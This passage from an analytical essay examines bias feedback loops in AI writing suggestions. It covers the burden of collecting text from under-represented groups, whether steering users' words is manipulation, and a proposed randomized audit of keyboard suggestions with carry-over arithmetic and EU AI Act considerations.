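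### Collecting more text from under-represented groups

None of these measures makes up for the missing text from people who have stopped using the product. Robust optimisation gives more weight to badly served users, but only to those who still contribute. A developer can instead ask people for text directly. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, for example, describes a plan to collect annotations and feedback from several under-represented communities.

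This places more work on those communities. If a group makes up a share s of contributors and the developer wants it to supply a share q of the text, each member has to contribute

q × (1 − s) / [s × (1 − q)]

times as much as everyone else. For a group that makes up 5% of contributors, reaching 20% of the text takes nearly five times as much from each member.

Members of a small community are easier to identify from their writing, and people who annotate slurs against their own group have to read them. Payment can compensate them for their time but does not determine how the developer may use the text. Black Americans in the survey by Sandoval and colleagues wanted to decide for themselves when a model uses African American English, and someone who sells samples of a dialect may still object to a chatbot that imitates it without being asked.

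The evidence that targeted collection would interrupt the participation loop is indirect. More text should help a model serve the group better, but people who have given up on a product may not notice that it has improved.

### Is it manipulation to steer people's words?

A developer who wants half of all fictional doctors to be women, and chooses suggestions to bring that about, uses other people's writing to pursue a goal those people may not share. Liu, Lee and Bai take this objection seriously. They compare their assistant to a nudge, such as making unhealthy food slightly harder to reach in a cafeteria, and note that critics consider some nudges coercive because people are not fully aware of them. They also acknowledge that a cafeteria nudge leaves all the food available, while their assistant removes some of the suggestions a writer could otherwise have used.

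Their defence is that writers can ignore or change any suggestion, and that many people want to avoid stereotypes but struggle to do so consistently. This is more convincing for stories than for their own experiment, because a suggestion about a fictional doctor can't misrepresent a real person or disadvantage a rival applicant. In the experiment, the model that produced the warmth and competence phrases had an altered version of a letter from Jennifer's internship supervisor, which participants never saw. An evaluator who accepted "courageous and decisive" may therefore have had no evidence for it. With real applicants, this would also have been unfair to John, who got only neutral phrases.

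Supporters of steering can reply that no suggestion system is neutral. A keyboard has room for only three words, and showing the most likely ones steers people towards the patterns of older text. Even explicit instructions to be neutral do not avoid the problem. When the neutral chatbot in the study by Hossain and colleagues wrote career plans by itself, it treated men and women equally but still favoured male-dominated occupations, which it recommended to 67.5% of each group.

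Leaving a model alone is also a choice, as the reply shows, but that doesn't make all choices equally acceptable. A developer can reduce the model's influence by withholding a suggestion, or make it more visible by offering several. Liu, Lee and Bai propose telling people about the steering and letting them opt in. They acknowledge that disclosure may weaken the effect, although some nudges work even when people know about them. The failed warnings about biased assistants suggest that disclosure might not weaken it much. For the same reason, disclosure alone would do little to protect people's autonomy, so they would also need an easy way to turn the steering off.

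### An audit that follows the writers

Liu, Lee and Bai call for longer studies of whether repeated use changes people's language and judgement, and whether the backlash persists. The following design would test these questions for a keyboard, along with the other links in the loop.

1. The auditors choose one main measure, such as the share of women among doctors whose gender the writer gives. They also decide in advance how large a harmful change they will tolerate.
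2. They recruit users from each group they want to compare, and everyone completes several stories without suggestions.
3. For eight weeks, a randomly chosen half use the keyboard with suggestions and the other half use it without.
4. The auditors then turn off everyone's suggestions and set new unaided stories, once immediately and again four weeks later.
5. They train one model on text from each half, using equal amounts, and repeat the trial with new users and the resulting models.

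The fourth step measures carry-over, the quantity missing from the earlier calculation of the loop's gain. It equals

(after − before, with suggestions) − (after − before, without suggestions).

Suppose the share of women in the texts falls from 30% to 24% for writers who had suggestions and from 30% to 29% for those who did not. Carry-over is then −6 − (−1) = −5 percentage points. Subtracting the second group's change removes effects that are the same in both groups, such as practice at the task.

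| Comparison | What it identifies | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday text from the two halves | Immediate effect of suggestions | Suggestions may also change how much people write |
| Unaided stories before and after | Carry-over | People without suggestions may use other AI tools |
| The same effects in different user groups | Whether some groups are affected more | Small groups differ by chance |
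| How many in each group switch suggestions off | First step of the participation loop | People may have reasons unrelated to bias |
| Models trained on text from each half | Effect of retraining | Two models can differ by chance |
| Successive model versions | Whether the effect builds up | The developer may have made other changes |

Several problems would make the loop look weaker than it is. Most phone users have already spent years with suggestions, so people in the half of the study without them may keep old habits. They will also read messages from people who still have suggestions. If badly served users drop out, the data from those who remain will make the results look too favourable. The auditors should therefore try to collect final stories from everyone, including people who stopped using the keyboard.

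Chance could also create an apparent effect where none exists, because two models trained on the same text can differ. The auditors should therefore train several copies on each half's text. Nemecek and colleagues used a similar check for watermarks, comparing watermarked text with unmarked text, and also two unmarked versions that differed only in their random starting point.

Fixing the threshold in advance prevents a company from deciding afterwards that whatever change it found was acceptable. It also prevents a product from passing merely because a small study found no significant change. Suppose the auditors will tolerate a fall of up to 3 percentage points in the share of women. They measure a fall of 1 point, with a 95% range from a 4-point fall to a 2-point rise. The fall is not significant, but the keyboard does not pass, because the true fall could be more than 3 points.

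The study would need about 760 stories in each half to detect the possible fall in female detectives, and more if each person wrote several, because one person's stories tend to resemble each other. Testing whether the effect differs between two user groups by that same amount would take about four times as many stories in total.

Large companies could run such a trial. Google has already compared user feedback on watermarked and unmarked text across nearly 20 million Gemini responses. But it ran the test itself and published only overall results, so outsiders cannot check the results. Nemecek and colleagues recommend accredited auditors and an agreed testing method for watermarks, and a keyboard audit would need both. They also found that no company with a deployed watermark reports its results by language or user group.

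Article 50 of the AI Act covers whether people can recognise machine-generated text, not how that text affects them, so it would not require this kind of audit. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence future inputs, but it does not prescribe a trial that follows users over time. These systems can include software that evaluates job applicants, but an ordinary keyboard would not normally qualify.
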